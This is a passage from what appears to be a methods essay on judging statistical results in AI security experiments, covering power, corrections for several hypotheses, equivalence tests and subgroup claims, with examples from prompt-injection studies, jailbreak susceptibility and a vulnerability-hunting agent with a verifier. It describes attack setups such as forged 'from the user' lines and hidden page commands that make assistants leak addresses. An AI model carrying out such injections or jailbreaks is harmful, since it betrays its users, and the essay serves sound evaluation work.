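where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 0.05 threshold, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Since *p*₂ appears on both sides, the researcher tries values until the two sides agree. With 100 trials per arm and rates of 10% and 25%, the right side is 10.5 + 4.4, or 15 points. The invented experiment is therefore about the right size for its claim, though Fisher's test would need about 113 trials per arm to reach 80% power.

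Han gives minimum detectable differences of about 43 percentage points for 20 trials and 19 for 100, and rightly treats the groups of 20 as descriptive only. The paper doesn't state the power, the threshold or the starting rate. The formula above reproduces both figures if the starting rate is 30%. For 30 trials it gives about 35 points, close to the 34 Han reports. Han's figures are reasonable for attacks that succeed fairly often, but they don't apply to every experiment with the same number of trials.

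| Starting rate | 20 trials per arm | 100 trials per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 points | 15 points |
| 30% | 43 points | 19 points |

Fisher's test, which Han used for these comparisons, would need somewhat larger differences than either row shows.

When the minimum detectable difference is 15 points, a smaller difference can still be significant. A rise from 10 successes in 100 to 22 in 100 is 12 points, and it is significant by Fisher's exact test (p = 0.03). A null result can also exclude some effects smaller than 15 points. For 10 successes in 100 against 12 in 100, the interval for the difference ends at 11 points, so it excludes anything larger than that. The minimum detectable difference is for planning, and once the data exist, the interval better describes which effects they exclude.

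### Power calculated after the result

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call post-experiment power calculations "fundamentally flawed" as an aid to interpreting results. After a null result, some researchers recalculate power using the observed difference instead of the registered one. They then take low power as support for the explanation that the effect is real but the experiment was too small.

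Observed power only restates the p-value, as the University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* explains. The higher the p-value, the lower the observed power. In a large sample, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%. Every non-significant result therefore looks underpowered by this measure, even when the experiment was large enough to rule out any important effect.

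Observed power can mislead badly, as the two null results from the beginning of the invented example show. The large-sample formula gives an observed power of about 8% for 2 against 3 in 20, and about 7% for 10 against 12 in 100. By this measure the larger experiment was slightly worse, yet it refuted the 15-point claim, while the smaller one left it open. Power against the registered 15 points, which the researcher could have calculated before the first trial, distinguishes the two experiments.

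Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts only part of this criticism. It defends some calculations with observed effects and objects to how people cite the 2001 paper. But it agrees that observed power usually provides little information about a single test, which is the use at issue here.

### Several registered hypotheses

Testing several hypotheses raises the risk of a false positive. Maiorano's main hypothesis was that safety training would block more attacks in at least one of five categories. If the training had no effect, five independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time. Every count in the experiment was zero, so none of the tests produced a false positive.

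Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With six hypotheses, the smallest has to be at or below 0.05/6, the next 0.05/5, then 0.05/4, and so on. When a p-value misses its threshold, the researcher stops and treats that result and all the remaining ones as not significant.

Han's main experiment compared attacks with and without a forged line claiming that a message came directly from the user. It tested three agent programs, each with a weak and a strong warning label, using 100 runs per arm. The six p-values were <0.001, 0.006, 0.015, 0.39, 0.52 and 1.00. Under Holm's method, the first two fall below their thresholds of 0.0083 and 0.010, but the third exceeds its threshold of 0.0125. That comparison becomes a null result, although the forged line raised the share of runs in which the model went along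 with the attack from 34% to 52%.

Han used the Benjamini-Hochberg method instead, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Its threshold for the third p-value is 0.025, so the comparison remains significant. Holm's method is better when a single false positive would have serious consequences, such as when any significant result would block a release. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search through many attacks where the researcher will retest any significant results. Either method is defensible if the researcher registers it.

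A stricter threshold always lowers power. For the rise from 10% to 25% with 100 trials per arm, a threshold of 0.05/6 cuts the power from 80% to 56% by the large-sample formula, so nearly half of such experiments would miss a true effect of exactly the registered size. A researcher who expects to correct for six hypotheses should therefore run more trials or, if only one of the six matters, make that one primary and label the rest secondary. No correction is needed when the claim requires every test to succeed, such as the claim that a change weakens all six models, because extra tests make that claim harder to support by luck.

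Losing significance after correction does not turn a result into evidence of no effect. In Han's third comparison, the uncorrected interval runs from a 4-point to a 31-point rise. Correcting the interval would widen it, so it would rule out fewer large effects.

### A p-value of 1.00

A p-value of 1.00 in Fisher's test means that no possible division of the successes between the two arms is more likely than the observed one. It doesn't show that the arms are equal. For one agent program with the weak label, Han recorded 72 breaches in 100 runs without the forged line and 71 with it, which gives a p-value of 1.00, as did the 2 successes against 3 earlier. The interval for the difference runs from a 13-point fall to an 11-point rise. Han reports the difference as not significant and doesn't claim that the forged line has no effect.

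When an attack never succeeds in either arm, the p-value from an exact test is always 1.00. With no successes to divide between the arms, only one table is possible, so its probability is 1. Three failures in each arm give the same p-value as 300. Several of Maiorano's comparisons between 0% and 0% have this p-value, and only their confidence intervals give any information about possible effects.

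To support a claim of practical equality, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. Even then, equal totals can hide differences on individual prompts. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1.00 whenever the discordant pairs split evenly. This would happen if 30 of 100 prompts worked only on the unchanged model and another 30 only on the changed one, even though 60 prompts had different outcomes.

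## Which results count as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive?

The researcher judges the registered claim by comparing the 95% interval for the effect with zero and with the smallest effect of interest (15 points), in a fixed order.

1. If a validity gate failed, there is no verdict, because the experiment may not have measured the attack at all.
2. If the upper limit is below 15 points, the result refutes the claim.
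3. If the upper limit is 15 points or more and the lower limit is above zero, the result confirms the claim.
4. If the upper limit is 15 points or more and the lower limit is zero or less, the result is inconclusive.

Once the gates have passed, every interval leads to exactly one verdict. If the upper limit is below 15, the claim is refuted. Otherwise, the claim is confirmed if the lower limit is above zero, and the result is inconclusive if it isn't. An inconclusive interval therefore always contains both zero and 15. If the change makes the attack much less successful, the whole interval lies below zero, and the claim is refuted at step 2.

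The order of the checks matters because a researcher who first tested for an effect above zero would count an interval from +1 to +3 points as confirming a predicted rise of at least 15 points.

### Four results under the rule

The intervals in this table use Newcombe's method.

| Unchanged model | Changed model | Observed effect | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 20 | 3 in 20 | +5 points | −17 to +27 | Inconclusive |
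| 10 in 100 | 12 in 100 | +2 points | −7 to +11 | Refuted |
| 10 in 100 | 30 in 100 | +20 points | +9 to +31 | Confirmed |
| 1,000 in 10,000 | 1,200 in 10,000 | +2 points | +1 to +3 | Refuted |

The experiments with 100 and 10,000 trials per arm can produce the same observed rates, 10% and 12%, and the same verdict. With 100 trials, the change may have no effect, but with 10,000 it almost certainly helps the attacker a little (p is about 0.000006). "Refuted" applies to the claimed size of the effect, so reporting only that word for the larger experiment would hide a real weakness. The interval always has to appear next to the verdict.

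"Confirmed" needs the same care, because the rise from 10 to 30 successes has an interval that starts at 9 points, so the true effect may well be smaller than the registered 15. The whole interval would be above 15 only if the attack succeeded at least 37 times on the changed model. A researcher could register that stricter standard, but if the true rise were exactly 15 points, the experiment would fail to confirm a true claim about 97% of the time, however many trials it had.

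The milder standard also has a drawback, because it can confirm a claimed rise of 15 points when the observed rise is only 10. With 10 successes in 100 on the unchanged model, up to 15 successes on the changed model refute the claim, 16 to 19 are inconclusive, and 20 or more confirm it.

How often each verdict comes up depends on the true effect. Suppose the attack's true success rate on the unchanged model is 10% and each arm has 100 trials. If the change has no effect, the rule refutes the claim about nine times in ten. If the true rise is 15 points, the rule confirms the claim about four times in five and wrongly refutes it about 3% of the time. If the true rise is 8 points, each verdict comes up roughly a third of the time. An experiment of this size can therefore distinguish no effect from a 15-point rise fairly well, but its verdict is close to random when the true rise is about halfway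 between.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

Step 2 is a significance test whose null hypothesis is that the change adds 15 points or more, rather than the usual null of no effect. For 10 successes against 12 in 100, a simple large-sample version gives a p-value of about 0.002. For 2 against 3 in 20, it gives about 0.17. These p-values distinguish the informative experiment from the uninformative one, whereas the p-values from testing against no effect, 0.82 and 1.00, do not.

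Equivalence tests became standard in drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that its product reaches the blood in about the same amount as the original. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) set out the usual method. Experts choose a lower and an upper bound for differences small enough to ignore. One test checks whether the data rule out a true difference at or below the lower bound, and another checks whether they rule out one at or above the upper bound. If both tests reject at the 0.05 level, the two products count as equivalent.

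This is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds. The interval is 90% because each test uses a 5% level, and a 95% interval would leave only 2.5% on each side. The true difference can't be beyond both bounds at once, so at most one test can wrongly reject, and both can use the full 5% without lowering the standard.

A non-inferiority test uses only one of the bounds, because it checks only that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Refuting the 15-point claim amounts to showing that the changed model's security is non-inferior with a margin of 15 points. The invented registration uses a 95% interval, so the test for refuting the claim is at the 2.5% level, which is stricter than the convention for equivalence tests. For example, with 10 successes in 100 against 16 in 100, the upper limit is 15.5 points with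 a 95% interval and 14.0 with a 90% one, so the result is inconclusive under the registration but would refute the claim under the usual convention. Either level is defensible if the researcher fixes it beforehand, but there is a good case for the stricter one in security, where wrongly refuting the claim means overlooking a real weakness.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that a study that tests for both a difference from zero and equivalence has four possible outcomes. If the equivalence bounds are 15 points either way, the four results in the table cover all of them. The 100-trial result of 10 against 12 is equivalent and not different from zero. The result of 10 against 30 is different from zero and not equivalent. The 10,000-trial result is both different from zero and equivalent, and the 20-trial result is neither.

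Before equivalence tests became common, drug researchers used what Schuirmann calls the power approach. They tested for any difference, and if the result was not significant, they estimated whether the study had at least 80% power to detect a difference that mattered. If it did, they declared the drugs equivalent. This method can make a less precise study more likely to pass, though it sounds reasonable and people still argue this way.

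In Schuirmann's example, differences of up to 20 units are small enough to ignore. A small study finds a difference of 10 with a standard error of 6. The difference isn't significant and the estimated power is adequate, so the power approach leads to a conclusion of equivalence. If a more precise study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, the difference is significant and the power approach no longer supports equivalence. The two one-sided tests reverse both conclusions, because the more precise study can exclude a difference of 20 and the small study narrowly fails to.

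The power approach would fail in the same way on the attack experiment with 10,000 trials per arm. The difference there is significant, so the approach could not refute a 15-point rise, even though the interval ends at 3 points. Schuirmann also calculated that the approach could wrongly declare equivalence 9.6% of the time in a moderately large study, and that this rate would approach 20% as studies grew. Many of its users believed the rate was at most 5%.

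Security researchers sometimes treat a non-significant result as proof that two values are equal. *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) proposes overwriting the low-order bits of a model's weights to destroy any malware hidden there. After a successful overwrite, an attacker who reads those bits back should get only half of them right, as if by guessing, so the share recovered should fall by 50 percentage points. Across five versions of the attack, the average fall did not differ significantly from 50 points (p = 0.745). In the supplement, Foundjem and colleagues call this the most critical test in the paper and state that failing to reject the null hypothesis "confirms" the result.

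The p-value doesn't confirm the claim, because five widely scattered values could have given the same p-value, and an erratic defence would pass such a test more easily than a steady one. The conclusion is probably still right. The five averages lie between 49.5 and 50.4 points, which gives a 90% interval of roughly 49.6 to 50.3. If Foundjem and colleagues had registered an equivalence test with a one-point margin, the same data would have supported the claim. Their mathematical argument that a complete overwrite leaves nothing of the payload in the overwritten bits is also better evidence than the p-value.

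### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

The rule depends entirely on the choice of 15 points, which can't be derived from the statistics. Schuirmann insists that experts in medicine and drug formulation should set the bounds, "not … the statistician!"

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking what the smallest difference is that would still support the theory or change clinical practice, and whether the field has a standard range. They also give an example of bounds based on a mechanism, in which a drug halves the force of a muscle and acidification might be the cause. Earlier work suggests that pH would have to fall by about 0.3 units to have this effect, so a researcher could cautiously set the bounds at 0.1 units either way. If the observed change is reliably smaller than 0.1 units, acidification can't be a sufficient explanation.

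For an attack, the smallest effect of interest is probably best set at the smallest rise that would make the developer withdraw the change. Suppose an assistant reads 2,000 pages with hidden commands every month. A rise of 15 percentage points means 300 more leaked addresses a month, and a rise of 5 points means 100. If 100 more leaks would be enough to stop the release, the smallest effect of interest is 5 points, and refuting a 15-point claim doesn't rule out a rise large enough to stop the release.

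Small thresholds require many trials. If the attack succeeds 10% of the time and the change has no effect, a large-sample calculation gives these numbers of trials for an 80% chance of refuting the claim.

| Smallest effect of interest | Trials needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 15 points | about 60 |
| 5 points | about 560 |
| 2 points | about 3,500 |

The number grows with the inverse square of the threshold, so halving the threshold takes four times as many trials.

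When neither theory nor cost determines the bound, Lakens suggests basing it on the available resources. The researcher decides how large a study is feasible and sets the bound at the smallest effect that study could reliably detect, which is about 0.4 standard deviations with 100 participants per group. This at least makes the study's limits clear, since a researcher with very few trials has to admit that the study can reliably detect only enormous effects. It seems a poor default for attack experiments, though, because trials on a model are often cheap and an operator's losses don't depend on how many the researcher could afford.

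In a replication, the bound can instead be the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, an approach Lakens takes from the psychologist Uri Simonsohn. One experiment with 21 people per group had reported that exposure to organic food made moral judgments harsher. A replication with 184 people used this approach to set a bound of 0.384 points on a seven-point scale. The observed difference was 0.03, and the test ruled out an effect as large as the bound (p = 0.004). The effect, if there is one, could still be large enough to matter, but it is too small for the original experiment to have detected reliably, which casts doubt on the original finding. The same method would suit an attempt to reproduce a published attack.

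The starting rate also matters. A 15-point rise multiplies a 10% success rate by 2.5 but a 1% success rate by 16. Drug regulators avoid this problem by using ratios. According to Tomek and colleagues, two drugs count as bioequivalent if the 90% interval for their ratio lies between 0.80 and 1.25. For rare attacks, a researcher should register a ratio or a much smaller number of points.

One objection is that the threshold is arbitrary, so the verdict is too. Tomek and colleagues reply that researchers may give different answers without this being a flaw, because inference always depends on context and an explicit threshold exposes that context to scrutiny. This only partly answers the objection, because a threshold can be explicit and still badly chosen. The objection has real force when the person choosing the threshold has a stake in the result. For example, a defender who registers 25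 points as the smallest effect of interest can refute the claim with a small and careless experiment.

Without a threshold, the verdict depends on the sample size, because a large enough experiment will make any non-zero effect significant and a small enough one will make almost none significant. Publishing the interval is a better safeguard, because the interval doesn't depend on the threshold. The interval for 10 against 12 in 100 ends at 11 points, so a reader who thinks a 10-point rise would matter can see that the result is inconclusive for that purpose, whatever the registration called it. Lakens makes the related point that a researcher's bounds don't entitle anyone to call an effect meaningless for everybody, and that people who care about smaller effects can run a larger study.

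### When the test and the interval disagree

Tomek and colleagues describe an equivalence test and its 90% interval as "a single decision expressed two ways". The test and interval can't conflict because both come from the same calculation. In the invented experiment, though, the interval and Fisher's test come from different methods, so they can conflict near the boundary, as they do for 10 successes in 100 against 20 in 100.

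The verdict in that case is "confirmed" because the registration made the interval decisive, but the researcher should mention that the result would have been inconclusive with 19 successes instead of 20. When two methods disagree over one reply, it is a sign that the data are on the boundary, and the sensible response is to register another experiment with more trials. Switching to Fisher's test would be wrong, and so would inventing a compromise such as "partly confirmed". If the registration hadn't named a deciding method, the researcher should report both results and give no confirmatory verdict.

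A tiny p-value and a refuted claim can be consistent. The experiment with 10,000 trials per arm gives both, because the p-value concerns an effect of zero while the verdict concerns an effect of 15 points. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes that a test of difference and a test of equivalence may both reject, neither may reject, or only one may.

### The verifier experiment

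Moutesidis's experiments on an AI agent that searches for security holes are a useful example because they produced nearly every kind of outcome, and he labeled most of them correctly. A second model, the verifier, checks the agent's findings, and ordinary code enforces the verifier's verdicts. The experiments were ablations, in which he removed a component to see what it contributed.

Moutesidis began with a pilot of 15 runs in five arms. One arm had every control, and each of the other four lacked one control. The first write-up called its main comparison "clean". He then had a language model review the pilot with instructions to find flaws that would invalidate the result, and very little of it held up.

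The program that judged whether findings were true was a keyword classifier tuned on the titles of those same findings. In 7 of the 15 runs, it labelled a finding false although another part of the system had treated a finding with the same title as real. Changing how the evidence was packaged moved the arm with every control from the worst score to the best. One prompt told the agent that it was part of "a controlled arm". The pilot's results also listed 15 of 15 runs in which the agent never touched a forbidden test server, although one of those runs had no measurement.

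In the pilot's most striking result, every run with the full set of controls scored above every run without the verifier. Three runs in each of two arms can be ranked in 20 orders by arm, and two of these separate the arms completely, so this happens by chance once in ten comparisons. Five arms make ten pairs, so chance alone would be expected to produce about one such separation, and the pilot found one. Moutesidis discarded the pilot as evidence about any of the controls and used it only as a list of mistakes to avoid.

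The registered experiment that followed had 10 runs with the verifier stage and 10 without. The primary hypothesis was that the stage would make the system withdraw more findings as false before the report went out. The median was 2 withdrawn findings per run with the stage and 0 without it (p = 0.00003), so the hypothesis was confirmed. But the stage is designed to withdraw false findings, so the hypothesis would have been hard to refute, and the result shows little more than that the stage was active in the runs meant to include it.

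The median share of reported findings that were true was 47% with the stage and 35% without it (p = 0.0087). Moutesidis calls this only preliminary support for the claim that the stage makes reports more accurate, because the judge was a model from the same family as the agent and humans had not yet done the registered check.

The share of listed flaws found was 25% with the stage and 20% without it, a null result (p = 0.158). The list contained one flaw twice, but removing the duplicate did not change the p-value. An advocate of the stage could have presented this as a 25% relative improvement, or as proof that checking the findings does not reduce the share of flaws found. Because no margin was registered, Moutesidis claimed neither a difference nor equivalence, and the four-step rule would yield no verdict either.

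Moutesidis registered margins for the next experiment, which had 40 runs on two practice targets. He switched the verifier and the code's acceptance rules on and off separately, which gave four arms. The verifier accounted for the effect on withdrawn findings, and no findings were withdrawn with the rules alone. For the share of listed flaws found, the margin was one flaw either way, and the medians were identical in all four arms on both targets. Moutesidis counts this as equivalence. That seems too generous, because each median came from only five runs, and equal medians don't by themselves exclude a difference of more than one flaw. Excluding it would require an interval estimate of the difference.

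He was stricter about the full system's loss of true findings, since a verifier that withdraws false findings may also withdraw true ones. His non-inferiority criterion required the lower confidence limit for the share of true findings kept to be at least 90%. The system kept 76 of 81, but the lower limit was 87.5%, so it missed the criterion.

This result counts as inconclusive, because missing the criterion isn't evidence that the system loses too much. The corresponding upper limit is about 97.5%, so the data are compatible with both a system that comfortably meets the standard and one that falls short. The system lost five of the 81 true findings and would have passed if it had lost three or fewer. It would also have passed if it had kept findings at the same rate with 210 true findings.

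One of the five lost findings was a genuine account takeover, which was rejected because another part of the system had blacked out the text the verifier needed to quote. Moutesidis could have used this to excuse the result, but he reports it as a fault to fix and leaves the verdict unchanged. Discounting that loss wouldn't have changed the verdict anyway, since with four losses the lower limit is still only about 89%. The true limit may be lower than he reports, because the 81 findings came from repeated runs on the same two targets and weren't independent.

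### Confirmed at 1.2 points

If a registration doesn't set the smallest effect that counts, it can also lead researchers to confirm an effect too small to matter. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) studied whether customers can tell when a reseller of AI models secretly replaces an expensive model with a cheaper one mid-conversation. One set of registered hypotheses concerned probes, which are prompts such as "flip a coin" whose answers help identify a model. Tian lists one of these hypotheses as "confirmed but negligible (+1.2 points)".

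The description is candid, and much better than "confirmed" alone. But the registered test evidently didn't require an effect large enough to matter, so the result counted as "confirmed", and "negligible" was a judgement made after seeing it. If Tian had registered a minimum effect of, say, 5 points, and the interval had ended below it, the same data would have refuted the hypothesis, and a summary table would show a failed prediction instead of a successful one.

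Tian did register a bound for the most important safety property of the paper's own detection method, which compares a suspect reply with several fresh replies from the genuine model to the same conversation. The method would be of little use if it often accused honest resellers, and the registered hypothesis was that it would do so in fewer than 10% of sessions. The observed rate was 5.6%, with an upper confidence limit of 8.8%. As with Moutesidis's non-inferiority criterion, the test is whether the confidence limit stays within the bound, and here it did.

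Two of Tian's other hypotheses are listed as "not confirmed", although the evidence on them differs greatly. The first was that a substitute model is harder to detect with probes when it takes over a conversation that the genuine model began. The estimated difference in detection was −0.6 points, with an interval from −2.5 to +1.3, so a large loss of detection is implausible. The second was that the new method beats a simpler one at detecting a cheaper model from the same company. The new method detected 78% of the substitutions and the simpler one 70% (p = 0.23), and an 8-point advantage could easily be real. With 5 points registered as the smallest effect of interest, the first hypothesis would have counted as refuted and the second as inconclusive.

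## When is "it depends on the type of model" a sound conclusion?

The four-step rule tests the average effect across models, so if opposite effects on different models cancel out, it will refute a claim that is true of half the models. "It depends on the type of model" is therefore sometimes the right conclusion after a failed prediction. But it is easy to reach, because in any set of results the effect will look larger on some models than on others.

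### What a phenotype is

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "phenotype" in 1909 to distinguish an organism's visible traits from the hereditary factors behind them, which he called the genotype. Doctors now also use the word for kinds of patient. In *ARDS Subphenotypes as a Guide to Therapy and Enrollment into Therapeutic Trials*, Villar, Szakmany and colleagues (2025) define a phenotype as an observable characteristic that researchers can measure and describe, and a subphenotype as a subset of patients with that phenotype who share specific features.

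Observable behaviour is a practical basis for sorting language models into types, since outsiders can usually see a commercial model's replies but not its weights or training data. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) treats partial compliance as a separate category of failure, because a partial answer may still help an attacker. It found partial compliance nearly twice as often in GPT-4.1 as in GPT-4o.

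Model security has no settled term for an effect that depends on the type of model, and "phenotype-conditional" is not established. The closest usage is probably in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026), which tested how well 11 models detect phishing emails under 10 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Adding the same permission increased the share of legitimate emails one model blocked by 2.6 percentage points, and the share another blocked by 65 points. Litvak sorts the models into three "disposition categories" to help explain such differences. However, the categories seem to describe how models respond to instructions, which is what they are meant to explain, and they contain fewer than four models each on average.

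The same experiments show that a model's phenotype depends on its settings. GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of phishing emails under one system prompt and 97% under another. A researcher who sorts models by type therefore has to test them under the same settings as in the attack experiment.

### An interaction, and a result that only resembles one

Suppose the developer makes the same change to models of two types, A and B, and the researcher runs 50 trials per arm on each type. The table gives two possible outcomes, with Newcombe's intervals.

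| | Unchanged | Changed | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, type A | 10 in 50 | 22 in 50 | +24 points | +6 to +40 |
| First case, type B | 22 in 50 | 10 in 50 | −24 points | −40 to −6 |
| First case, pooled | 32 in 100 | 32 in 100 | 0 points | −13 to +13 |
| Second case, type A | 10 in 50 | 22 in 50 | +24 points | +6 to +40 |
| Second case, type B | 10 in 50 | 14 in 50 | +8 points | −9 to +24 |
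| Second case, pooled | 20 in 100 | 36 in 100 | +16 points | +4 to +28 |

In the first case, the pooled interval ends below 15 points, so the registered claim is refuted under the rule. That verdict would badly mislead an operator who used a type A model. The pooled effect of zero also depends on the mix of models. If four-fifths of the models in use were type A, the average effect would be a rise of about 14 points.

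An interaction is a difference between groups in the size or direction of an effect, and the test for it compares the two effects directly. In the first case they differ by 24 − (−24) = 48 points. Each of the four success rates contributes *p*(1 − *p*)/50 to the variance of that difference, so its standard error is

√(0.0032 + 0.0049 + 0.0049 + 0.0032) = 0.127, or 12.7 points

The difference is 3.8 standard errors from zero (*z* = 48 ÷ 12.7), so chance alone would very rarely produce a difference this large (*p* ≈ 0.0002).

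The second case is easier to misread, because the effect is significant for type A but not for type B. Under the four-step rule, the claim is confirmed for type A and inconclusive for type B. There is no good evidence that the types differ, since the gap between the two effects is only 16 points, with a standard error of 12.4 (*z* = 1.3, p ≈ 0.20). Many researchers would still write that the change weakens type A models but not type B models.

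*The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) illustrates this mistake with two studies. One estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and the other estimates 10 with the same standard error. The first estimate is clearly significant and the second is far from significant. But the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, so the two studies are quite compatible.

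In the second case, the pooled result is the better summary, and it confirms the claim. But the null result for the interaction doesn't show that the change affects both types equally, because the interval for the difference between the effects runs from −8 to +40 points.

A test of whether an effect differs between types of model is usually inconclusive, because such differences, called interactions, are hard to detect. With two groups of equal size, the standard error of the difference between the effects is about twice that of the average effect, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many trials as detecting an average effect of the same size. An experiment with 50 trials per cell has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between types of about 35 points. It would need about 235 trials per cell to have the same chance of detecting the 16-point difference in the second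 case.

The registration also has to say whether the researcher will compare effects in percentage points or as ratios, because choosing afterwards often lets the researcher decide whether there is an interaction. Suppose the attack's success rate rises from 10% to 20% on one type of model and from 30% to 40% on the other. Both rises are 10 percentage points, so there is no interaction on that scale. As a ratio, the effect is larger on the first type, where the rate doubles, than on the second, where it increases by a third, so there is an interaction.

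### A null trial reread by type of patient

Medicine has more experience than model security with reanalyzing null results by type. Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe form of lung failure with many causes. The HARP-2 trial gave 540 ARDS patients in the UK and Ireland either simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that also reduces inflammation, or a placebo. It found no significant difference in days off the ventilator, organ failure or deaths.

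Calfee, Delucchi and colleagues (2018), in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes and differential response to simvastatin*, sorted 539 of these patients using latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people with similar measurements. They used only measurements from before treatment, including age, blood pressure drugs and two markers of inflammation, so outcomes played no part in the sorting. Two groups fitted the data best, with 186 "hyper-inflammatory" patients and 353 "hypo-inflammatory" ones. Earlier work had found similar groups in three American cohorts. Calfee and colleagues had predicted before the reanalysis that the hyper-inflammatory patients would benefit more, though the trial's overall result was already known.

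| Deaths within 28 days | Simvastatin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-inflammatory | 27 of 84 (32%) | 46 of 102 (45%) |
| Hypo-inflammatory | 29 of 178 (16%) | 30 of 175 (17%) |

The hyper-inflammatory patients survived significantly better with simvastatin (p = 0.008), and the others did not. Calfee and colleagues concluded that the two subphenotypes "responded differently" to the drug. But they also report interaction tests with p-values of 0.14 for mortality and 0.15 for days off the ventilator, so this is the second case again.

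The other p-values look stronger than they should. The 0.008 comes from comparing survival curves, which use the timing of deaths, while comparing only the number of deaths (27 of 84 against 46 of 102) gives about 0.07. A test across all four combinations of treatment and subphenotype gave p < 0.0001, but it would probably have been significant even if simvastatin did nothing, because hyper-inflammatory patients died much more often than the others on either treatment.

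The reanalysis produced a plausible hypothesis, but later trials have not confirmed it. SAILS, another null trial, tested a different statin, rosuvastatin, in ARDS patients with infections. Its reanalysis, *Latent class analysis of ARDS subphenotypes*, again found the two groups, but according to a review, *Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, rosuvastatin did not help the hyper-inflammatory group. One proposed explanation is that one statin dissolves in fat and the other in water. That could be true, but explanations like this narrow the hypothesis each time a trial fails to support it.

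*Simvastatin in Critically Ill Patients with Covid-19* (Hills, Lorenzi and Berry, 2023) reports another large trial of the drug. Based on 2,684 patients, the trial found a 95.9% probability that simvastatin was better than no statin. This fell short of the 99% threshold set in advance, so the trial did not establish a benefit. It also did not select patients by phenotype, so its main result can't show whether the drug works better in one group than in the other.

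*The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* describes the direct test, a trial called PANTHER that determines each patient's inflammatory phenotype before assigning a treatment and then examines the effect within each phenotype. Simvastatin is one of the treatments. Villar and colleagues doubt that even this trial is justified yet. They point out that after more than a decade of research, no validation study had confirmed that choosing treatments by these subphenotypes helps patients, and suggest that the original signal may have been a false positive.

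The groups may not be stable. In the simvastatin trial, doctors followed the recommended gentle ventilator settings only 20% to 39% of the time, so the ventilator may have caused some of the inflammation that defines the hyper-inflammatory group. A model's behaviour can also depend on its settings.

### What makes a claim about types credible

A claim that an effect depends on the type of model deserves belief if it meets these conditions.

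1. The researcher sorts the models without using the results of the attack.
2. The registration names the types and predicts which one will show the larger effect.
3. An interaction test supports the difference.
4. The researcher tries only a few ways of sorting the models.
5. The difference appears again in new models.

Clinical researchers use a similar checklist called ICEMAN, which Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues published in 2020. For a randomised trial, users rate whether the researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supports it, whether an interaction test makes chance an unlikely explanation, and whether the researchers tested only a few characteristics. If the characteristic is continuous, such as age, users also rate whether the researchers avoided arbitrary cut-offs. Under ICEMAN, chance is a very likely explanation when the interaction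 p-value is above 0.05, so the simvastatin finding does poorly on the third question despite doing well on the first.

The choice of cut-off matters for models too. A model's refusal rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, so a researcher who is free to draw the line between "refusing" and "complying" models at 60%, 70% or 80% has three chances to find a difference.

The classic warning about subgroup analysis comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and streptokinase in more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin reduced deaths from vascular causes by about 23%. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988) then divided the patients by star sign, which nobody believes changes how aspirin works. Aspirin appeared to increase deaths by 9% (standard deviation 13) among those born under Gemini or Libra and to reduce them by 28% (standard deviation 5) among everyone else.

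The Gemini and Libra example passes an interaction test. The two effects are 37 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation of that difference is about 14, so *z* is about 2.7 and the p-value is below 0.01. The result is still misleading because the investigators picked those two signs after seeing the data. There are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, and at least one pair was very likely to look odd by chance. Passing an interaction test is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, to conclude that an effect differs between subgroups.

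False positives also accumulate across subgroups of models. If there is no real effect and 10 independent subgroups are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Models can be grouped in many ways, such as by developer, size, release date, open or closed weights, and refusal rate. As with several main hypotheses, a correction can control the false positives, but only if the researcher counts every grouping they tried.

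Sorting models into "resistant" and "susceptible" by how often the attack succeeds on the unchanged versions can make a change with no effect appear to affect the two groups differently. Suppose the attack has a true success rate of 30% on each of 20 models, the change does nothing, and the researcher runs 20 trials per arm on each model. Some models will have low rates before the change by luck alone, so the lower half will average about 22% and the upper half about 38%. After the change, both halves will average about 30%.

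The change then appears to raise the success rate by 8 points on "resistant" models and lower it by 8 points on "susceptible" ones. An interaction test that ignores how the researcher chose the groups typically gives a *z* of about 2.4, which looks significant. This is the same pattern as in the first case, but here it doesn't reflect a real difference between the groups. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and the researcher can avoid it by sorting the models on separate behaviour, or at least on separate trials.

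### Can harmless behaviour predict vulnerability?

Sorting on separate behaviour works only if that behaviour has something to do with the attack. The evidence on this is mixed, though encouraging.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, mapped models so that those giving similar answers to the same questions were close together. They used a model's nearest neighbours on the map to predict how often jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse) would succeed on it. They repeatedly split 79 models at random into 50 whose success rates they knew and 29 whose rates they had to predict. With small sets of questions, combining the map with the model's own test results predicted its success rate better than using the average rate for models from the same provider.

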